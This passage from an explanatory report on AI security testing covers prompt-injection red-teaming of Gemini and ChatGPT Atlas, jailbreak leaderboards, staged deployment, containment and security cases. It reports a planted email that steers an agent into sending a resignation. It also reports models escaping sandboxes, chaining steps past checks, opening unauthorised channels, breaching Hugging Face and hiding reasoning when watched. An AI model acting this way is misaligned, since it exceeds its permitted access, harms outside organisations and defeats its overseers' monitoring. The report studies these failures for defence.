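| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall of 47 percentage points is a real improvement. Attacks using random tokens almost stopped working, even against the calendar tool, which the training had left out. But the best attack in ordinary language still worked on the calendar nearly every time. The 18% is an average over many old attacks, while the 94.6% is for the best new attack in one scenario. An attacker would use the best attack available.

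The training had taught the model to resist many example attacks but had not removed the underlying weakness, which is that models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they read. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the benefit. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the attack training.

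A second defence helped far more in the worst case. The researchers added a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With it, TAP's success rate on the calendar was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The warning might also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. In all these tests, the researchers assumed that the model had retrieved the malicious item, and they left out the other safeguards in Google's products, so the results don't estimate the risk to an ordinary user.

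### Automated attacks on the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an agent that can click and type in a user's browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker proposes a prompt injection, and a simulator returns a full record of how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times before submitting it.

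In one attack it found, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in reports from outsiders.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and plans to test against imitations of any real attacks it detects. The account gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became.

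OpenAI expects the work to continue because prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, a competing browser company, had similarly warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

### Comparing results over time

To compare success rates from month to month, the team has to fix the same conditions as when it compares two versions, including the attacker's access, the search budget and the judge. The wording of the attacks can change, because the team is measuring what a particular kind of attacker can find within that budget.

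The attacking program is hard to keep constant. OpenAI builds its attacker from its most capable models, so the attacker improves as they do. A stronger attacker makes the search more useful, but it can also make an unchanged assistant look less secure. A change of attacking model also made Franco's comparison of Claude versions uncertain. When the email team upgrades its attacker, it should run the old and new attackers against the same version of the assistant to measure the difference.

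Benchmarks need similar care when their publishers revise them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, first released its jailbreak benchmark as version 0.5 in 2025. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreaks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the rewritten ones. The resilience gap, which is the drop in the safe-response rate, was therefore 7.57 percentage points.

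The gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models have since become much more robust, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smallest models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier figure. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, which lowered the overall average. Those three models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misclassified their answers.

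Version 1.0 has two features that help with comparison. Each model's plain requests serve as its own baseline, and the benchmark grades each model against a reference model:

relative score = model's unsafe-response rate / reference model's unsafe-response rate.

Comparing a model with a reference model corrects for some changes in the judge but not others. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 12% of the time and the reference model does so 8% of the time. The relative score is 12/8, or 1.5, which earns a grade of "Fair". If a stricter judge raises both rates by half, to 18% and 12%, the score stays the same. But if the stricter judge instead adds 5 percentage points to each original rate, the score falls to 17/13, or about 1.3, and the grade improves to "Good".

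The judge's errors are a serious problem. In a sample that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have labelled at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses unsafe, about twice the share it actually did. Its error rates on the benchmark must therefore have been different, and they remain unknown.

The email team can avoid some of these problems by running its old and new test suites on one unchanged version of the assistant before retiring the old suite. Any difference in the results must then come from the tests. MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train on them. The team could do the same on a small scale by hiding some attacks from the engineers who make the repairs.

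### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, compared seven models from four companies in two rounds, during the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They used these combinations to request help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks.

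To save money, Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests in each domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half moved on to the full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
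|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in any one domain, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in any one domain, if one exists |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested in the first round, had no universal jailbreaks either. The expert set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more.

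Testing found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, possibly because their providers' systems blocked most plain biological requests before the model answered. But in a check against human labels, the automatic judge missed a third of successful biological attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The judge probably misses fewer of the clearest successes, since ten jailbreaks reached the threshold on Grok 4.3, but it may still have missed universal jailbreaks on the other two models.

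Some techniques raised the attack success rate on both Grok and Gemini across all five domains, while others helped mainly with one model or domain. No combination of techniques was a universal jailbreak for the Claude or GPT models. A provider can therefore learn from attacks on a competitor's model, but still has to search for attacks on its own.

Timm and colleagues present the leaderboard as a minimum standard. They fixed every attack in advance and left out adaptive methods, which can be especially effective against the most robust models. They also tested the models through direct chat requests without an agent's tools, so the results don't measure how well an email assistant would resist prompt injection.

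### What different testers find and miss

Human testers often find the first examples of a new weakness. Google's staff found the first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand, but they could not repeat that work for every new version. Experience also makes the search for attacks much more efficient. The red-teamer's combinations produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in 77% of cases, compared with 6.3% for random combinations.

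But the expert and random attacks succeeded in much the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-domain pairs. The red-teamer had mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. *SoK* likewise finds that attacks based on human-designed strategies often reuse a few fixed patterns.

Automated attackers can try thousands of variations and repeat the search after every update. As the Atlas programme showed, they can also find strategies that people missed. But they find only attacks that meet their designers' definition of success. A program rewarded for making the assistant send mail would not count an attack that made the assistant give the user false advice. Searches against well-defended models can also be expensive.

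Outside institutes can compare companies and bring skills that a developer's own testers lack. The US government testers who broke into ChatGPT Agent, for instance, combined prompt injection with conventional software flaws. But outsiders may have access only to the public product, and tests run every few months can miss a weakness that appears and disappears between them.

In a bug bounty, a company pays members of the public who report weaknesses in its product. Bounties can attract people with unusual ideas and a strong reason to keep trying. For example, attacks from the prize contest described in the opening section worked far more often against one specially trained model than attacks from earlier benchmarks did.

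Bounties are less useful for measuring security. People concentrate on the weaknesses that pay, and they usually report the attempt that worked but not how many failed. A month without reports might mean that the assistant is secure, that the reward is too small or that nobody tried. The company can learn more by inviting a known group of testers and paying them to record their hours.

### What failed attacks can show

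The leaderboard can show that flaws exist but never that they don't, which is an old objection to software testing. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of all combinations would. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so Claude Fable 5's perfect result is compatible with hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks made from the same known techniques.

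Failed attacks do carry information about how hard it is to find a flaw. Suppose skilled testers attack the email assistant for *T* hours without success. If they would find new weaknesses at a constant average rate, then with 95% confidence that rate is below about

3/*T* per hour.

After 600 hours without success, the team could claim that testers with the same skill, tools and access would need at least 200 hours on average to find a weakness. The claim would not cover better attackers, but it would be more useful than saying only that the assistant passed.

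The time to a first successful attack can also help the team compare versions, but one search on each is too few. If the old version fails after 5 hours and the new one after 40, the second search took eight times as long as the first. Even if both versions were equally secure, a ratio at least that large would occur in one comparison out of nine. If five independent testers attack each version and the average times differ by the same factor, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

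Timm and colleagues express effort in money. Their estimate is roughly

cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination,

with an adjustment for combinations that are minor variations on one idea. Changing their assumptions altered the dollar amounts but not the order of the models. If the attacker skipped the cheap first screening, for example, the typical cost for one domain rose from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,200 for the Claude and GPT models is a lower limit based on how many combinations failed, so a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it.

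The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's skill. Universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common for Grok 4.5 as for Gemini 3.1 Pro with random combinations, but only 1.7 times as common with the expert's combinations.

Measuring an attacker's effort can also show that a repair has achieved little. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 to find one nearly as good on Gemini 2.5. These figures count the queries needed to find the best attack rather than the first successful one, but they don't suggest that the attacker's work became harder. A new technique or a leaked tool could also suddenly make an attack much easier, without any change to the assistant. The email team should report the date of each search along with the testers' skills, tools and hours, and search again when attackers' methods improve.

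## Moving from research to internal use to public release

However hard the email team attacks its assistant, its test mailboxes will differ from those of real customers. The team can learn more by letting a few people use the assistant before everyone else does. In a staged release, a developer widens a model's access in steps, and checks the evidence before each one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to people outside. A developer can divide the last stage in two by starting with a small group of outsiders. For the email assistant, the stages might look like this:

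| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated research | Invented mailboxes, with no internet | Containment and monitoring | Attacks on the sandbox fail, and the model obeys restrictions during long tasks | Any contact with the outside world |
| Employee use | Staff mail, company files and parts of the internet | The model's own behaviour, permission checks and live monitoring | Weeks of real work without a serious breach, and an explanation for every alert | A harmful action that the tests had not predicted |
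| Limited outside access | The mailboxes of a few customers who have agreed to a trial | The finished filters and permissions, with monitoring | The assistant resists outside testers and real mail from strangers | An attack that would work on other customers |
| General release | Any customer's mailbox | The same, plus a previous version ready to restore | Continuing tests and monitoring | A new attack that the team can't quickly block |

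During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet rely on alignment (training a model to act as its developer intends). It runs models in sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the work from the real one) and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually attack this containment by trying to get online or to contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI's September guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend attacking it with checkpoints from the current training run. Later checkpoints might escape a sandbox that contained earlier ones.

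Employees need the model to do real work, so they give it more access. At OpenAI this can include more of the internet, the Slack messaging system, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company then depends more on alignment, controls in the surrounding software, and live monitoring for data leaks and attempts to get around restrictions.

A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards. An internal advisory group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

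A developer may also have to restrict a model because of its capabilities, even if it has not misbehaved. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the deployment of any model with High capability, defined as capability that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. It also requires safeguards during development for models with Critical capability, which could open new routes to severe harm. In August 2026, tests suggested that the unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security standards.

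Outside testers sometimes get access to a model before employees have finished their trial. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red-teamers tested snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training in the months before its launch. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess models during training and internal use. The four can get checkpoints, training data and source code if they need them for an assessment. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards.

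OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Why a gate at public release comes too late

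METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developers should not treat an unreleased model as completely safe, because of the risks of theft and internal use. Testing the model just before public release can't prevent either risk.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that researchers often work with versions that don't refuse requests, which would be especially useful to a malicious employee or an intruder. Models also increasingly write the code that developers use to build later models. By June 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code. If a model introduces a fault into the software that tests its successor, it can weaken the evidence at every later gate.

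AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying a model's public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, employees may be using the stronger model to build the next one while outsiders can examine only an older one.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from a chart in METR's report on the company. Between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most employees were on average about 5 points ahead of the public ones on the report's capability index. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders could then examine any model used to build its successor. But the rule would also give companies a reason to release models early, before employee use had produced much evidence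 about them.

### Failures during tests and trials in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest example of a gate working after employees had begun using a model. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and given employees limited, monitored access to it. The model then misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

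In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction. In another case, the model got past an automatic check by taking a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone.

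OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. The company judged the missed actions to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

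The trial revealed a danger that the earlier tests had missed. However, a developer can't always undo what a model has done by withdrawing it from employees. OpenAI quickly took down the published results, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work. Later, a Claude model that another company was testing also used the method.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, warns that repairing each failure as it appears can leave the underlying problem to cause a much worse one later. Replaying old situations doesn't answer that objection, for the same reason that blocking old attacks doesn't show that new ones will fail. The weeks of further use are better evidence, because employees gave the model new tasks.

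A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both had their usual safeguards removed, according to Transformer. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had also set up unauthorised communication channels, according to OpenAI's investigation, which is summarised in CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

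Removing refusals helps testers measure a model's full ability, but refusals also protect outsiders during the test. The testers had removed that protection from models they were asking to hack, so the containment had to work without it. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in late July that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Tests meant for simulated targets can do harm if they reach real ones. If the email team accidentally connected its dummy mail tool to a working mail server, for example, a successful test attack would send real messages to strangers. The team should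 therefore check the test environment before putting a model in it, by running harmless programs that try to make outside connections.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model still in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had spent August strengthening its research environments, so the incident showed that a known risk can remain after repairs. It also showed that a model can do harm before anyone formally tests it, because it may run code and use tools thousands of times during reinforcement learning. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without any live internet access.

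### How quickly a developer can intervene

OpenAI has published several measurements of its monitoring and pauses. All the figures below are the company's own.

| Measure | Figure reported by OpenAI | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in a replay of the Hugging Face incident | About 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face | OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay |
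| Alert in the September incident | Within 15 minutes, with human review 3 minutes later | One incident |
| Stopping a model's output | At most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop | Excludes the time needed to detect the problem and decide |
| Cost of monitoring | About 20% extra computing power for the model use being monitored | An estimate that varies between tasks |
| August pause | Two weeks | Covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment |
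| September pause | 11 days | Covered training and evaluation of the most capable models |

Business Today reports the alert times, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives the cost, and IT之家 reports the September pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the length of the August pause. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it tried smaller ones and collected more evidence about the model's behaviour.

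The 35-second limit applies to a system called Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks to confirm that the job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher stops the job, the model produces no more output for it. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put this control in the software that runs the models because that software is more uniform than the many research programs that use them. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

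Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started, because, as CIOL points out, the research program may keep running without further output from the model. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system, how many false alarms have stopped work, or any independent measurements of the system.

Recognising a problem usually takes much longer than 35 seconds. Under the rules it announced in August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, a dangerous task could continue for just over an hour.

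That would have been fast enough in the July incident, if the replay is a fair guide. But the long-running model needed only about an hour to get around its sandbox, and an email assistant could send a confidential file in seconds. The email team therefore needs a permission check to prevent quick attacks, though it can use monitoring to limit longer ones.

### A fixed wait before internal use

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum delay between training a model and using it inside the company. It would work like this:

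1. The developer regularly saves checkpoints during training and sends an auditor a hash of each one.
2. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.
3. Employees can then use it for other work.

A legislature would set the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Longer waits might be needed because some problems take time to appear, especially those involving memory, long tasks or many agents working together. The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

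Training could continue throughout. annawang considered also blocking training of the next checkpoint, but decided that developers would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay and could produce a sudden jump in ability when training resumed.

A fixed period is attractive mainly because nobody can shorten it by hurrying the tests, so managers who want a new model for their own research would have less reason to rush the testers. The hash would also let the auditor confirm that employees were using the exact weights the developer had registered.

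Deciding when the clock should start is harder. If every new set of weights restarts it, even a small repair causes a delay of at least ten days, and a developer might leave a known fault in place to avoid that. annawang also considers starting the clock at an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one. The experiments by Chang and colleagues give this some support, because small models with the same base were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. But Lu and colleagues found that models with similar refusal rates could diverge after one more stage of training. The rule would have to specify which changes restart the clock and which tests the developer must repeat.

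Deciding which models to cover is also difficult, because a developer needs tests to know whether a model is substantially more capable, and early tests often underestimate ability. annawang proposes a penalty for developers who wrongly claim that a model is exempt, but leaves the size of the penalty undecided.

Ten days would be short compared with existing outside evaluations. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation.

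Anthropic adopted a narrower rule on 30 November. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the company may lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which it says helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

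Anthropic's rule is meant mainly to slow the cycle in which models help build better models. Unlike annawang's proposal, it allows other internal use during the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises the exemption for safety and security work, because the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as making models more capable. It also objects that outsiders can't check the delay to training, because they didn't see the original schedule or the start of the run. An auditor who held the hashes and the usage records could check a waiting period much more easily.

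Required waiting periods would slow research by an uncertain amount. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly less capable.

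Gould and Bostock treat this as a weakness because they assess the wait as a way to slow AI development. For security testing it is an advantage, since it suggests that developers could get two months to examine each new model while slowing their research only modestly. The estimates depend on one model of how AI research speeds up, so they are a rough guide at best. Developers who want a larger slowdown would need other measures. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable to a delay, but would ideally use both.

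The estimate leaves out losses to competitors. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that a company that waits alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. A law that applied to every developer in a country would reduce that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

### What a small trial can reveal

Limited use produces evidence that laboratory tests can't. Employees make requests that testers wouldn't think of, and their mailboxes contain years of real correspondence. They also use the assistant with its real tools, so the team no longer has to assume that a simulated mailbox behaves like a real one.

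Real use also helps in assessing a model that can recognise tests. Rodriguez reports that in about half of its tests, Astra could tell it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in those tests hard to interpret. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Ordinary work gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, although a closely monitored trial may still provide some.

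An internal trial may be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose 200 employees each make ten requests a day to an AI assistant for 20 working days, and nothing serious goes wrong. If those 40,000 requests were independent, the team could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3/40,000, or one in 13,000. If the assistant then handled 5 million requests a day from customers, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 375 failures a day.

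The same calculation can help the team decide how fast to expand. If a stage of *n* requests passes without a failure and the next stage has *g* times as many, the expected number of failures in the next stage could be as high as

(3/*n*) × *gn* = 3*g*.

Going straight from 40,000 requests to 5 million makes *g* 125, which gives the 375 failures. If the team first expanded to 200,000 requests, *g* would be 5 and the limit would be 15. The team would probably learn about the fault after it had harmed far fewer people. The calculation assumes that requests in the next stage resemble those in the previous one, which is less likely when the assistant moves from employees to customers.

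Attackers' behavior makes the trial even less representative. Few strangers will know that a company's staff are testing an email assistant, so hardly any incoming mail will contain attacks designed for it. Someone who does find a weakness during the trial has good reason to keep it secret until general release, when they could use it against more mailboxes. A trial without incidents is therefore better evidence about accidents than about attacks, and the team still needs red-teamers to attack the assistant at every stage.

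Adding more users can't make up for a short trial if a failure takes time to develop. For example, the assistant might save a false note in its memory today that causes a breach only when the user asks about a contract three months later. A two-week trial would miss this however many people took part. The email team can partly compensate by giving a test copy of the assistant an old mailbox, moving the copy's clock forward through several months of mail, and planting malicious messages whose effects should appear only near the end.

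## The assurance argument and the changes that reopen it

By the end of its trial, the email team has attack results, code inspections, drill reports and several weeks of logs, and must decide whether they justify giving the assistant to more people. A security case combines such evidence into an argument that someone else can check. The idea comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

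A written argument is especially useful for a system that keeps changing. If the team has recorded which results support which claims, it can work out what an update affects without starting again.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the assistant cannot send mail outside the company". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a log showing that the permission check rejected 10,000 forbidden messages. The argument is the reason for thinking that the fact supports the claim. Here, the reason is that every outgoing message passes through the check and the 10,000 messages covered the different ways of naming a recipient. If the assistant can also send calendar invitations, which bypass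 the check, the argument fails even though the log is still accurate.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for applying the method to advanced AI. It describes four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: the system is unable to cause one, control measures would stop it, the system could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge the system safe. The first three also fit ordinary security. A weak model may be unable to follow a complicated malicious instruction, a permission check limits what any model can do, and a model trained to resist prompt injection is trustworthy in a limited sense.

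An update can weaken some of these arguments more than others. A more capable model can undermine an argument from inability, and almost any retraining can make a model less trustworthy. Arguments based on controls in conventional code are affected least, so the email team should use those controls to support its most important claims where it can.

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power usually start from a precise specification, break the claim about the whole system into claims about its parts, and check each part. Once they have validated a design, the argument mostly holds until they change the design. *A Structured Approach* lists several reasons why this is harder for AI. One is that developers discover what a model can do only after training it.

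There is often no agreed right answer to measure a new system against, so developers argue that it is no worse than what it replaces. A team building an email assistant, for example, could argue that it leaks no more private mail than employees do by mistake. But nobody established that the employees' leaks were acceptable, so the comparison would show only that the risk had not grown.

### A security case for the email assistant

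Suppose the team wants to support the claim that the assistant is secure enough for 500 employees to use for the next three months, against strangers who can email them but have no other access to the company. The team divides this claim into five smaller ones and sets a threshold for each before testing.

| Claim | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside mail:** the assistant can't send data outside the company | No forbidden call gets through | Engineers read the permission check's code, listed every route out and ran 10,000 generated calls, as if an attacker controlled the model |
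| **Resistance:** a malicious email rarely makes the assistant propose sending private data to the wrong colleague | Upper 95% bound of 1% or less | 3 successes with 1,000 different malicious emails |
| **User approval:** users usually reject such a message | Lower 95% bound of 80% or more | Users rejected 46 of 50 planted messages |
| **Recovery:** the team can stop the assistant and restore the last version within 30 minutes | Every drill succeeds | Five drills, the slowest taking 18 minutes |
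| **Matching:** the assistant in use is the one the team tested | Every item matches | The model's dated version name, hashes of the team's own files and a behavioural fingerprint |

The results meet every threshold. Three successes in 1,000 attempts give an upper bound of 0.8% on the success rate, if the test emails represent those that strangers would send. The 46 rejections give a lower bound of about 82% on the rejection rate.

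The argument joining these claims is that no private data can leave the company, that two safeguards protect against it going to the wrong colleague, and that the team can quickly end any attack that succeeds. The team also writes down its assumptions that the attackers are not employees, that the staff directory is accurate, and that no internal address forwards mail to an outside one.

It would be tempting to multiply the two bounds. If the model fails on at most 0.8% of attacks and users miss at most 18% of bad messages, both would fail on only about 0.14% of attacks. But that calculation assumes independent failures, and an email that fools the model may also produce a message that fools the user. *R-BED* recommends a bound that makes no such assumption. If safeguards fail with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both fail lies between

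max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

For the email assistant, that is between 0 and 0.8%. Unless the team can show that the failures are independent, it can claim only an upper bound of 0.8%, which user approval does not lower.

### Tracing the effects of a new model

*R-BED* proposes a way to limit retesting when the provider replaces the model with a new version. The team records which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. When a component changes, the team looks up the effect on the evidence in a table.

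| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Evidence marked "review" needs a person to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a stated deadline but can't support a new decision, such as giving the assistant more authority. Invalid evidence can't support any decision, existing or new, and any claim that relied on it becomes unresolved.

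If the team counts the new model as a major change, the five claims fare as follows:

| Claim | How its evidence depends on the model | Status after the change | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside mail | Not at all, because the test assumed that an attacker chose every output | Supported | Confirm that the code and the format of tool calls are the same |
| Resistance | Critically | Unresolved | Resend the 1,000 emails and search for new attacks |
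| User approval | Relevant, because the new model may write more convincing messages | Supported until the retest deadline | Plant 50 messages written by the new model |
| Recovery | Peripherally | Supported after review | Confirm that the provider still offers the old version |
| Matching | Critically for the model, not at all for the team's files | Unresolved | Record the new version name and take a new fingerprint |

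Most of the evidence still holds in some form, but the claim about the whole assistant doesn't, because it depends on all five parts. Nobody can undo the disclosure of private mail, so *R-BED* would classify it as a high-consequence harm and rule out full deployment until the team restored its evidence of resistance.

In the meantime, the team could keep the old version or restrict what the new one does. *R-BED* requires such a restriction to include a tested control, outside the model, that blocks the route to harm. Giving the new model to 5% of employees would reduce how many people a failure could affect but wouldn't prevent the failure. Letting the model draft messages without being able to send them would block this route.

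Suppose the retest produces nine successes in 1,000 attempts. The measured rate of 0.9% is below the 1% limit, but its upper bound is about 1.6%, so the claim remains unresolved. If the true rate is 0.9%, the team would need tens of thousands of attempts to show that it is below 1%, and repairing the assistant would probably take less work.

### Errors in the tracing

This method relies on the dependencies people declare. *R-BED* illustrates it with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In the first tests, a malicious note in a retrieved document led to a forbidden refund request in 3 of 20 cases. The developers then added a server check that rejects refunds over a limit, and none of 60 forced attempts got past it. The record for that evidence lists the model as a critical dependency, so a major model update invalidates the evidence.

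That seems too strict, because the claim is that the check works whatever the model does, and the testers forced the requests rather than waiting for the model to make them. A weaker declared dependence would have kept the evidence in use and saved a retest. Declaring too little dependence is more dangerous, because evidence then still appears valid after a change that has invalidated it. *R-BED* guards against one form of this error by requiring that evidence listing no dependencies be retested after any change larger than a patch.

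The team also has to judge the size of each change. This is difficult for changes to a model, because one that sounds minor can have large effects. Earlier sections described quantization that transformed models' behavior and harmless-looking examples that weakened refusals. When evidence depends critically on the weights, the team should treat any change to them as major for that evidence unless tests show otherwise.

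Many small changes can also add up to a large one. The default table treats each patch separately, and *R-BED* acknowledges that its model doesn't cover their cumulative effect. The email team could require a full retest after, say, ten patches or three months, whichever comes first.

Finally, a change to a conventional part of the system can undermine the claim that looked most secure. If the team adds the calendar tool but keeps the old model, the results from the 1,000 malicious emails are still some evidence of how the model treats email. But the claim about outside mail is no longer supported, because calendar invitations are a new route out of the company that the list of routes doesn't include.

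### Keeping the case up to date

Some changes are not announced, and some evidence becomes less reliable even if the assistant stays the same. *R-BED* separates four activities that people often group together as continuous assurance. The timings below are its defaults for the highest of four priority levels.
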